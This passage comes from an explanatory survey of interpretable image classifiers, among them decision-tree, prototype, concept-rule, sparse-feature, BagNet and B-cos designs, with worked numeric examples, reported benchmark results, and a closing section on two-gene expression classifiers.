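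The encoder had also done most of the classification, because its training had already separated the ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the same kind of tree dropped to 64.5%, while the network scored 75.9%. Most designs therefore fit the encoder and the rules to each other. These designs differ mainly in what a single test checks.

| Design | What one test checks | Where its meaning comes from |
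|---|---|---|
| Neural-backed decision tree | Whether the image fits one group of classes better than another | A noun looked up after training |
| ProtoTree | Whether the image contains something close to a stored part | A patch of a training photograph |
| Rules over concepts | Whether certain named properties are present or absent | Concept labels |
| Information pursuit | Whether one named property is present | Concept labels |
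| QPM | How active five features are | Highlighted areas that people inspect after training |

### A tree built from the last layer

A network's final layer has one list of weights for each class, and classes with similar lists get high scores from similar images. Neural-backed decision trees, the design that Wan and colleagues propose, turn these lists into a tree:

1. Scale the lists to the same length, then repeatedly join the most similar classes or groups until one group contains everything.
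2. Give each group the average of its classes' weights.
3. For a new image, calculate the weighted sum of the features for both branches at every node, and convert the two sums into probabilities.
4. Multiply the probabilities along the path to each class, and predict the class with the highest product.

Because a group's weights are an average, its weighted sum is simply the average score of its classes. The test "animal or vehicle?" checks whether the animals' scores are higher on average than the vehicles' scores. Here is an invented example with four classes:

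| Class | Score | Probability of its group | Probability within the group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.289 |
| Dog | 1.8 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.236 |
| Ship | 3.4 | 0.475 | 0.961 | 0.456 |
| Truck | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.039 | 0.019 |

The animals average 1.9 and the vehicles 1.8, so the first test slightly favours animals. The model still predicts a ship, because the choice between ship and truck is clear. Being able to recover from an early mistake makes the tree more accurate. But a reader who followed the stronger branch at each node would arrive at "cat".

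Ordinary training teaches a network to separate individual classes but not groups of classes, so Wan and colleagues add a second loss for the products in the last column and increase its weight during training. With the 18-layer network, the tree scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10. It scored 77.1% on CIFAR-100, about a point above the original network. On ImageNet, a tree built on a different network scored 76.6%, 0.6 points below that network.

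The groups have no names at first, so the software names each one using WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. It picks the most specific noun that covers every class in the group, so a group of cats and dogs is named "mammal". However, the network groups classes by appearance, and a bird can look more like a plane than like a cat because birds and planes are both photographed against the sky. WordNet has no noun for things photographed against the sky. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their trees contain many groups of this kind, based on a setting (fish and boats) or a shape (pencils and wires).

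The researchers checked some of the names using classes that the tree had never seen. For example, they showed turtles to a tree trained on CIFAR and counted how often the node that separates animals from vehicles chose "animal". On these tests, the trees were at least 8 points more accurate than the original networks, and 16 points more accurate at telling carnivores from hoofed animals. This is decent evidence for the names they tested, although a node could also choose correctly by recognising a background such as grass. A tree built from WordNet would have an actual noun for every group, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was three points lower.

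### A tree of image parts

A picture at each node of a decision tree gives the reader more information than a noun. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, a tree in which each node checks whether one learned part appears anywhere in the image. In the paper's example, the model identifies a scarlet tanager because it finds a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

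As in ProtoPNet, the software measures the distance d from the prototype to the closest cell of the encoder's grid. The right branch, for "present", gets a weight of

$$p = e^{-d},$$

and the left branch gets the rest. A distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the weight to the right, and a distance of 2 sends 14%. ProtoTree trains as a soft tree, so gradient descent can adjust the encoder and the prototypes together. A separate update sets the class probabilities in the leaves.

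After training, most leaves either predict one class or give all the classes nearly the same probability. The second kind contributes almost nothing, so the software removes leaves whose highest class probability is at most 1%. (An even split among 200 species gives each one 0.5%.) If this removes every leaf in a branch, the software removes the branch's prototypes too. It then projects the remaining prototypes onto patches of training photographs, as ProtoPNet does. The table gives averages over five runs on CUB and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car.

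| | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of tests | 9 | 11 |
| Prototypes before pruning | 511 | 2,047 |
| Prototypes after pruning | 202 | 195 |
| Accuracy before pruning | 82.21% | 86.58% |
| Accuracy after pruning and replacement | 82.20% | 86.58% |

Once trained, the tree can also send each image down a single path instead of splitting it between branches. On the bird images, the leaf with the most weight gave the same prediction as the full soft tree 99.9% of the time. Taking the stronger branch at each node matched the full tree for 98.7% of images and had an accuracy of 82.07%. An explanation is then one path of three to nine tests, 8.3 on average. This is a large improvement on the convolutional trees of Bertsimas and colleagues, where a reader might need 50 leaves to account for half of an answer.

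ProtoTree was more accurate than ProtoPNet, which scored 79.2% on the birds with 2,000 prototypes, but the comparison is uneven because ProtoTree had a larger encoder that had already been trained on wildlife photographs. Two black-box models in the same table did better than a single ProtoTree, scoring 85.8% and 87.5%. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2%, between those two scores, but each prediction then took up to 45 tests.

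Some of the tests clearly rely on the wrong feature. One node separated gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. Showing the patch at least lets a reader spot that mistake. But Nauta and colleagues also found prototypes whose matches they couldn't explain, a problem shared by other prototype models. The tests near the top of the tree, which every image goes through, were sometimes less clear than those near the bottom, probably because a single patch has to divide 200 species into two groups. A "not present" result is also hard to check, because the reader has no matching part to look at.

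### Rules over named concepts

If a concept model has scored images for concepts such as "red body" and "crest", the simplest option is to train an ordinary decision tree on those scores. The tree is as readable as one for medical records, provided that the concept scores are right. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) tests this option and proposes a more flexible one, which stores a small set of rules and uses a neural network to choose among them.

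Each rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it doesn't matter. Take the photograph of a cardinal with its crest lowered. Rounded to yes or no, its scores are yes for a red body, a black face and a cone-shaped bill, and no for a crest. Suppose the book contains two rules for "cardinal":

| Rule | Weight from the neural selector | Does it hold? | Adds |
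|---|---|---|---|
| Red body AND crest | 0.1 | no | 0 |
| Red body AND black face AND cone-shaped bill | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 |

The model gives "cardinal" a probability of 90%, and the second rule is the explanation. A user can check that the rule holds, but not why the selector gave it more weight, because the selector is a neural network that works directly from the image. If the selector had swapped the two weights, the probability would have been 10% with the same concepts.

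Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any answer, regardless of which concepts are present. Suppose the book contains the rules "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". The selector can produce a yes by picking the first rule, and a no by picking the second if any concept is absent and the third otherwise. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the positive examples they apply to. A rule gets full credit for each concept that matches the example, half credit for ignoring a concept, and none for contradicting it.

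Some properties of the model are still certain. A "yes" requires at least one rule in the book to hold, so any condition shared by all the rules is met in every "yes", whichever rule the selector picks. Both cardinal rules require a red body, so the model never classifies a bird as a cardinal if its red-body score is no. Debot and colleagues used software to verify a similar property on photographs of celebrities: the model never predicts wavy hair for a person it has marked as bald. They could do this before anyone used the model, which is impossible with most neural networks. The proof covers only the step from concepts to answer, so the model can still predict wavy hair for a bald man if the encoder fails to mark him as bald.

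The table compares the methods on three tasks. The first is to add two handwritten digits, using the digits as concepts. The second is the same but without concepts for 0 and 1. The third is to get three attributes of a celebrity's photograph right at once.

| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, concepts missing | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree over concepts | 96.7% | 77.6% | 49.6% |
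| Rule book with neural selector | 97.3% | 94.7% | 63.2% |
| Black box | 83.3% | 83.3% | 65.3% |

With a full set of concepts, the plain tree does nearly as well as the rule book, and a person can follow all of it. The rule book does better when concepts are missing, presumably because its selector uses information from the image that no named concept covers. In that case, the selector acts much like a side channel in a concept model.

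People can also write rules themselves. In one experiment, the rulebook was too small to hold all the correct rules for digit sums, and the model learned some wrong ones. When the researchers added correct rules halfway through training, the model began to use them and corrected the others in every run.

### One question at a time

Information pursuit uses named concepts too, but it looks at them one by one and stops when it has enough. At each step it picks the question whose answer it expects to reduce the uncertainty about the class the most:

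$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_q \; I\big(q(X);\, Y \mid \text{answers so far}\big).$$

Suppose a bird is equally likely to be a cardinal, a summer tanager, a blue jay or a bluebird. The uncertainty is 2 bits, the amount resolved by two yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining species evenly. "Does it have feathers?" provides no information. "Does it have a black necklace?" is true only of the jay and provides 0.81 bits on average. "Is the body red?" splits the four evenly and provides a full bit, so the method asks it first. If the answer is yes, asking about the necklace no longer helps, since neither red species has a necklace, and "Does it have a crest?" identifies the species. In effect, the method builds only the path through a decision tree that is needed for this image.

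These gains are hard to calculate exactly for real images, so a later version, variational information pursuit, trains one network to pick the next question and another to predict the class from the answers so far. A reader can still check the questions and answers but can no longer work out why each question was chosen or how the answers led to the prediction.

*Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard method misclassified an ultrasound scan of a malignant breast tumour. The answer to the first question was "yes", which made the model slightly more confident that the tumour was malignant. The method then moved to two questions that are usually informative, but in this scan the concept predictor was very unsure about both and answered them wrongly. The model's confidence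 dropped, and it classified the tumour as benign.

The improved version also gives the question-picking network a measure of how uncertain each answer is. In one example, it started with question 5, then used question 6, and by the fifth step had reached a prediction of "malignant". Across five medical collections, it was about 5 points more accurate on average than the standard method and used 20% fewer questions.

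The sequences can still be long. For one set of skin images, the model used an average of 23 of the 38 available concepts, compared with the three questions for heart-attack patients. The answers weren't very reliable either, as the concept predictor's AUC on these images was only 71%. The diagnosis was still right about 90% of the time, possibly because some answers are wrong in a consistent way and so still help to identify the disease.

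### Five features per class

Another way to shorten the explanation is to keep the final weighted sum and remove nearly all of it. An ordinary ResNet-50 calculates each class score from 2,048 features. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, reduced this to 50 features in total and five for each class, all with a weight of 1. If $S_c$ is the set of five features for class c, the class score is

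$$y_c = \sum_{j \in S_c} f_j.$$

This is more like a checklist in which every item counts equally than like a rule, and it makes two classes easy to compare. In one trained model, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The shared features cancel, so the difference between the two scores is the difference between the two remaining feature values. This suggests that the model may confuse the breeds when the head isn't visible, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph of a Doberman where this happened.

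They build the model in three stages. First, they train an ordinary network with an extra penalty that encourages its features to respond to different places in the image. Next, they choose the 50 features and assign them to classes by solving

$$\max_{W,s} \; \sum_{c,d} a_{c,d}\, w_{c,d}\, s_d \;-\; s^{\top} R\, s \;+\; b^{\top} s.$$

Here $s_d$ is 1 if the model keeps feature d, and $w_{c,d}$ is 1 if class c uses it. The first term rewards features that correlate with their classes (a), the second penalises keeping similar features (R), and the third favours features that respond to a small area (b). Every class must have exactly five features, and no two classes may have the same five. Finally, the method freezes these assignments and retrains the encoder to suit them.

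The limit of 50 features matters as much as the limit of five per species. With 200 species and five features each, an average feature must be used for 20 species, so it can't become a detector for just one. Features tend to become such detectors in PIP-Net, where some are active almost exclusively for a single class. Two earlier models from the same research group, the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, have the same limits but use weights other than 0 and 1.

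| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Features in total | Features per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | – | 731 (birds) | 12 (birds) |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 | 5 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 50 | 5 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 |

QPM loses only 0.3 to 1.9 points despite removing more than 97% of the features, although the bird photographs were easier than usual because they were cropped to the bird. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same three stages to a vision foundation model, a large network meant as a starting point for many tasks.

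But the features don't have names, so a person has to look at the highlighted areas and decide that a feature means "head". Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the checklists with the attributes that people had marked in the bird photographs. For the 25 most similar pairs of species, the similarity between QPM's checklists was 48% of the similarity between the attributes, compared with 34% for ResNet-50. So QPM reflects human judgement better than the others, but still rather loosely.

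### When one feature means several things

A QPM feature can be polysemantic, meaning that it has more than one meaning. Training rewards a feature for being active on all the classes that use it, so a feature that detects "curved beak OR round headlight" can work if some of those classes are birds and others are cars. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training QPMs on birds and cars together. Many features were used for both, although birds and cars have little in common except colour.

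MonoQPM takes a finished QPM and splits its features, one at a time:

1. Collect the training images that belong to the feature's classes and that the model classified correctly.
2. For each image, record what share of each channel in the earlier layers is active.
3. Compress this record to a single number that separates the classes as well as possible.
4. Fit one bell curve to these numbers, then two, three and so on, and keep the version with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Each curve counts as one concept.
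5. Link each class to the concepts that its images tend to fall under.

The method found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature for the bird images and 4.9 for ImageNet. If every bird feature had 2.6 concepts, a checklist of five features could stand for more than 100 combinations of concepts. On the mixed collection, the method separated bird concepts from car concepts perfectly for all three convolutional encoders, without any information about which was which.

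The new concepts change the scores of the less likely classes. Suppose a feature contributes 3 points to a gull with a total of 12 and to a truck with a total of 5. The gull has the highest score among the feature's classes, so the model treats the gull's concept as present, and the truck loses its 3 points and drops to 2. The researchers designed the split so that the top prediction never changes. Choosing concepts by score is awkward for explanations, since the model reports the gull's concept partly because the gull already had the highest score.

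To test whether the splits were useful, the researchers had each model output a set of labels large enough to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. At a guaranteed rate of 88% on ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's. A simpler method, which splits each feature's classes into groups with similar weights in the original network, achieved much of the same improvement. On the bird images, a score for how plausible the wrong labels seemed fell from 2.75 to 1.97 with MonoQPM and to 2.00 with the simpler method. With a transformer as the encoder, MonoQPM improved this score but made two other measures slightly worse.

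Norrenbrock and colleagues chose a test based on predictions because a network may use distinctions that people have no words for. The test is a sensible way to detect mixed features, but it can't show whether a person would understand the features once they are separated. Someone still has to look at example images for each concept and work out what they have in common.

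## Can a prediction be split into contributions from image regions?

Some networks compute each class score as a sum with one term for every patch or pixel of the image. A map of those terms is an exact breakdown of the score, whereas a saliency map only estimates afterwards which pixels mattered. The best networks of this kind come within about two percentage points of ordinary networks' accuracy on ImageNet. But these exact maps show only where the evidence is and how much it counts, not what the network detected there, and some are hard to read.

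### Scoring each patch separately

The simplest of these models is the BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which cover a single position and so don't enlarge the receptive field. Each list of learned features then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide (depending on the version), in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores:

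$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ contains the 2,048 learned features of patch i, and $w_c$ contains the weights for class c.

In this invented example, a photograph has only four patches, and the model has to choose between two birds:

| Patch | Score for flamingo | Score for stork | Adds to the flamingo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Pink feathers | 5 | −1 | 1.50 |
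| Legs | 2 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Water | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Average or total | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

A lead of 1.5 gives the flamingo a probability of 82%. The feathers account for the whole lead, because the other three patches cancel out. Suppose someone covers the feathers with a grey square that scores zero for both birds. The other patches keep their scores, so both averages become 2.25 and the model can no longer choose. A reader can work this out from the table without running the network again. (Real patches overlap, so covering one area changes every patch that includes part of it.)

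An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages its features over all positions before the final weighted sum, so software can draw a similar map for it. But that map has the same problem as ProtoPNet's boxes, because the features at each position can depend on the whole photograph.

BagNets make it easy to see why a photograph was misclassified. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches with the highest scores for each class. The model recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. It recognised book jackets mainly by their text, which led it to confuse them with T-shirts and websites. It also mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of patches that showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

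### How much does recognition depend on overall shape?

A BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged. If an image shows two black dots 100 pixels apart on a white background, a model with 33-pixel patches can't distinguish dots that are side by side from dots that are one above the other, because no patch contains both. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

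The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's five highest-ranked of 1,000 categories.

| Model | Patch width | Share of the image in one patch | Accuracy (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary network | whole image | 100% | 90.1% |

Before deep learning, the best models of this type counted local features and reached about 75%. Patches of 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

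VGG-16 doesn't seem to use overall shape much either. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps local textures but breaks up the objects. Many of the scrambled images are very hard for people to recognise, but VGG-16 still scored 79.4% on them. In another test, they masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true in VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

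BagNet maps also helped locate the evidence that other networks used. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that a map ranked highest, about 13% of the image. When the map came from the 17-pixel BagNet, ResNet-50's average probability for its original answer fell to 0.26. The best of four saliency methods, all computed on ResNet-50 itself, lowered it only to 0.38.

These results suggest that local texture is enough to identify most ImageNet categories, but they don't show that overall shape is useless. Many of the categories are animals with distinctive fur or feathers, and allowing five guesses makes the task easier. A BagNet would have much more trouble with a task that depends on the distance between two parts. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they keep their feature grids at a higher resolution.

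### Finding early eye disease

BagNets suit diseases whose signs are small and local. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina of people with diabetes, and its early signs include microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches on about 34,000 retinal photographs. They added a penalty to the training,

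$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{\text{patches}} |\text{patch score}|,$$

which pushes most patch scores towards zero, so that only a few regions affect the diagnosis.

The model classified 90.6% of test images correctly, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But it detected only 70.9% of the images with disease, compared with 76.5% for ResNet-50. On ten image collections from other sources, each network was more accurate on five.

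The software draws up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 test images, and 94% of the boxes contained at least one marked lesion, compared with 66% of boxes based on a common saliency method for ResNet-50. Six ophthalmologists took 11.7 seconds per image to grade images with the BagNet's boxes and 15.9 seconds when they saw only the model's answer, but their overall accuracy was about the same.

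Two clinicians looked at 30 healthy images that the model had confidently called diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor for advanced disease, where lesions can cover large parts of the retina.

*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with a transformer so that the model can relate distant parts of the retina. The model still produces a map for each disease grade in a single pass, but each area of a map may now also depend on parts of the image outside the corresponding patch.

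### One weight for every pixel

B-cos networks split a prediction into exact contributions without limiting the receptive field. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit of the network. The weighted sum in an ordinary unit, $w \cdot x$, depends on the lengths of the weights and the input as well as on the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

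$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat{w} \cdot x) \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}.$$

Take a unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), and give it two inputs of length 5:

| Input | Angle to the weights | Cosine | Ordinary unit, same weights | B-cos unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0° | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 53° | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

The B-cos unit responds fully to the input that matches its weights and much less to the other. A larger B increases the difference. With B = 3, the second output would be 1.08.

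For any particular input, the cosine is just a number. So for (5, 0), the unit does the same as an ordinary unit with weights 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). All the units in a layer together then act as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L \cdots \tilde{W}_2 \tilde{W}_1\, x = W(x)\, x.$$

This works for two layers as follows:

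1. The input is (3, 4). The unit above outputs 5, with effective weights (0.6, 0.8).
2. Another unit in the same layer has weights (1, 0). Its cosine is 0.6, so its effective weights are (0.6, 0) and it outputs 1.8.
3. A unit in the next layer has weights (0.8, 0.6) and receives (5, 1.8). The cosine is 0.956, so its effective weights are (0.765, 0.574) and it outputs 4.86.
4. Multiplying through both layers gives a total weight of 0.803 for the first pixel and 0.612 for the second.
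5. The pixels therefore contribute 0.803 × 3 = 2.41 and 0.612 × 4 = 2.45, which add up to 4.86.

For a photograph, the matrix has one row for each class. Multiplying each entry in a row by the corresponding pixel value gives a map of contributions that add up to the class score.

The sum is exact only if the network adds no constants. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that such constants made up most of the gap between the two leading classes in some small networks. They therefore removed the constants from their convolutional networks. Their vision transformers still add numbers that encode each patch's position, so the pixel map is incomplete for these models.

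*SIC* (2025), a paper on an image classifier with B-cos explanations, acknowledges that the matrix also changes with the image. So although a B-cos map divides up the actual score exactly, it doesn't predict what the score would be without a region. For the input (3, 4), the first unit's output of 5 splits into 1.8 from the first pixel and 3.2 from the second. Setting the second pixel to zero would reduce the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a fall of 3.92 rather than 3.2. A BagNet map does predict the effect of removing patches when they don't overlap.

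### Why the weights come to resemble the object

For any given image, many ordinary networks also amount to multiplying the image by one matrix and adding a constant. If a network replaces negative results with zero, each unit is either on or off for that image, and the rest is linear. But the weights in this matrix usually look like noise. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos design to graphs (data made up of linked items), points out that the weights of such networks don't generally match the input the way B-cos weights do.

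Training aligns the weights of B-cos units with patterns that are common in images of each class, such as wheels or beaks. It pushes the network to give the right class a high score, which requires strong outputs throughout the network. In an ordinary unit, larger weights can strengthen a weak response. But a B-cos unit's weights always have length 1, so its output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights point in the same direction as the input.

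The networks represent each colour with two numbers, its value and 1 minus its value. In the usual format, a black pixel consists of zeros, so it adds nothing to a weighted sum. The second number lets black pixels contribute and also allows software to display the weights in colour. In the published examples, the weights for a class look like a cut-out of the object, even though nobody masked the background.

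### Do the maps point to the right object?

Böhle and colleagues tested this on 3 by 3 grids of photographs, each from a different class. For each class, they measured the share of positive contributions that fell on the photograph of that class. Contributions spread evenly across the grid would score 11%. The table compares the network's own contributions with Integrated Gradients, a common saliency method.

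| Network | Map | Evidence on the right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | its own contributions | 90.2% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 57.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 26.9% |

The test is somewhat favourable because the researchers built the grids from photographs the network had classified correctly with the highest confidence. It also checks only whether the evidence falls on the right photograph, not whether it falls on a sensible part of the object.

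The B-cos ResNet-50 classified 75.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. The other ten convolutional networks trained with the standard schedule lost 0.5 to 2.0 points. With longer training, a 152-layer B-cos network reached 80.2%, 2.1 points below its ordinary version. Some designs lost more, including a ConvNeXt model (5.0 points) and the smallest vision transformer (10.3 points). The largest transformers lost less than one point. The 2022 version of B-cos also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks.

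### Converting an existing network

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted existing trained networks. They changed the first layer to accept the doubled colour values without altering the network's output. Then they set B to 2, removed the constants, and trained the network further to recover its accuracy.

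For an 18-layer ResNet, raising B and removing the constants increased the share of evidence on the correct photograph from 21.4% to 87.6%. Raising B alone increased it to only 47.2%, so the full gain required both changes.

| Network | Original accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
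| Small vision transformer (ViT-S) | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% |

Five of the 12 converted networks were more accurate than the originals, although the additional training may explain some of the improvement. The newer ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points, so conversion can reduce the accuracy of a carefully tuned network. On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and needed only about a fifth of the training time to match them.

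The conversion didn't require keeping the weights at length 1. Most B-cos networks since 2023 contain layers that rescale the outputs, which cancels the effect of the weights' length. The cosine factor is therefore probably the main reason the weights are readable.

Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, a pair of networks that match images with text. Its map shows which pixels make a photograph similar to a phrase such as "a photo of a cow". The evidence was initially spread widely over the image. It became much more concentrated when they explained only the image positions most similar to the phrase, but that map no longer accounts for the whole image's similarity to the phrase. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) has since applied the design to networks that generate images.

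### Other models that add up contributions

Sengupta and Anastasio (2023) kept a medical classifier's encoder and trained a decoder to produce a map whose pixels add up to the classifier's score (*A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers*). They tried this with two classifiers on each of three tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, and the new model's accuracy was always within about 0.3 points of the original's.

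The map's pixels add up to the new model's score, but this is a weaker kind of exactness because training compares only the sums, which would stay the same if all the bright pixels moved to a corner. The training goal doesn't require the bright areas to cover the abnormality, though they generally did in the published examples. Each pixel of the map can also depend on a large part of the original image.

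Self-explaining neural networks add up learned concepts instead of pixels:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i$ measures how strongly concept i is present, and $\theta_i$ is its weight for this image. Training penalises weights that change sharply when the image changes slightly, so the weights better indicate how a small change would affect the prediction. The explanation is shorter than a pixel map, but the concepts, like QPM's features, have no names.

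Neural additive models are generalized additive models whose curves are small neural networks. They are much better suited to measurements taken from an image, such as the area of a calcium deposit, than to raw pixels.

### Exact maps that are hard to read

Varying the parameter B tests whether exactness is enough, because the contributions in a B-cos map without constants add up exactly at any value of B. When Böhle and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with B = 1, the maps looked noisy and did poorly on the grid test. Both the maps and their scores improved as B rose to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.4%. Exactness did not change, so the improvement must have come from how the weights matched the image.

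Even with a higher B, a network can learn to reach the right total in a strange way. Some of the 2023 networks gave every class a large positive contribution from the edges of the image, then used the object to subtract points from the wrong classes. For a photograph of a dog, the map for "dog" would mostly highlight the border, which accounts for the sum correctly but is of little use to a reader. Böhle and colleagues changed the training goal so that wrong classes needed a score near zero instead of a very negative one. After that change, the maps mainly highlighted the object.

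In medical images, a network's own maps can also overlap poorly with the annotated areas of disease. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured this overlap as the area the map and annotation share divided by the area they cover together. In one set of results, the B-cos network's own maps had an overlap of only 1.6%, compared with 11.5% for a saliency method applied to the same network and 4.6% for a modified B-cos network designed to remove artefacts from the maps. Part of the gap probably comes from the measure, because a map of scattered pixels can't fill an annotated area even if every pixel lies inside it. Still, a doctor looking for a clear outline may prefer the saliency map, even though it is less faithful.

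Even a clear, exact map doesn't show whether the network used a wing's colour, bars or outline, and neither does a prototype match. BagNets narrow the possibilities because a 33-pixel patch can't contain much. But the network that scores each patch has about as many layers as ResNet-50 and is no easier to follow. Brendel and Bethge claim interpretability only for the way the model combines its patches. They also report that thresholding the patch scores to zeros and ones, with a suitable threshold, lowered accuracy by only 3–4 points, so the exact size of each contribution may matter less than the map suggests.

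*FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which split the learned features into separate concepts. The network's score is then a sum over concepts, and the B-cos layers trace each concept back to the pixels that activated it. For example, a reader can see that one concept added 3 points to the score and that the pixels that activated it are on a wing. The contributions in both steps match the network's actual calculation, but people still have to name the concepts.

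## Do the same problem and remedies apply to text, sound and other data?

The same problem appears in any data where the same element means different things in different examples. It is severe for sound and brain recordings, milder for text, and mostly absent from tables of gene activity, even very wide ones. Models that sum contributions are easier to interpret for text than for images. Prototypes are harder to use outside images, because few people can recognise a stored piece of brain activity at a glance.

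| Data | One element | Does it mean the same in every example? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-expression table | The activity of one gene | Yes, apart from differences between laboratories |
| Text | One word | Partly, because the words around it can change its meaning |
| Sound, or an EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) | One reading of pressure or voltage | No |

### Two genes out of thousands

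A gene-expression table has a row for each patient, and its columns measure how active the patient's genes are. Edelman, Toia and colleagues (2009), in *Two-transcript gene expression classifiers in the diagnosis and prognosis of human diseases*, used a table with 43,931 columns, 56 times the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. It covered only 68 patients, each with one of two tumours of the digestive tract, called GIST and leiomyosarcoma. One comparison separates them:

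- IF the gene OBSCN is more active than the gene PRUNE2, THEN GIST
- ELSE leiomyosarcoma

This rule is a top-scoring pair. The software finds it in four steps:

1. Rank all the genes by activity within each patient.
2. For every pair of genes i and j, count how often i ranks below j in each class of patients.
3. Score the pair by the difference between the two frequencies,

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|\,P(R_i < R_j \mid \text{class 1}) - P(R_i < R_j \mid \text{class 2})\,\big|,$$

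   where R is a gene's rank. If i ranks below j in 90% of one class and 20% of the other, the score is 0.7.

4. Keep the pair with the highest score. A new patient gets the class in which their order of the two genes is more common.

The GIST rule classifies all 68 patients correctly. When Edelman and colleagues left out each patient in turn, repeated the search on the other 67, and classified the one left out, they got 66 right, or 97%. The standard staining test is 87% accurate, according to CancerNetwork's *gene pair test distinguishes gist leiomyosarcoma*.

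With 68 patients, a pair of genes is very unlikely to match every diagnosis by luck, even with 965 million pairs to choose from. If the order of each pair were a coin toss in every patient, about 1,840 pairs would match all the diagnoses by chance with 20 patients. Each extra patient halves that number, and with 68 patients the chance of even one such match is about 1 in 150 billion. Doubling the number of genes quadruples the number of pairs, and two more patients offset that increase. A wide table therefore needs few extra examples, provided that some short rule is true.

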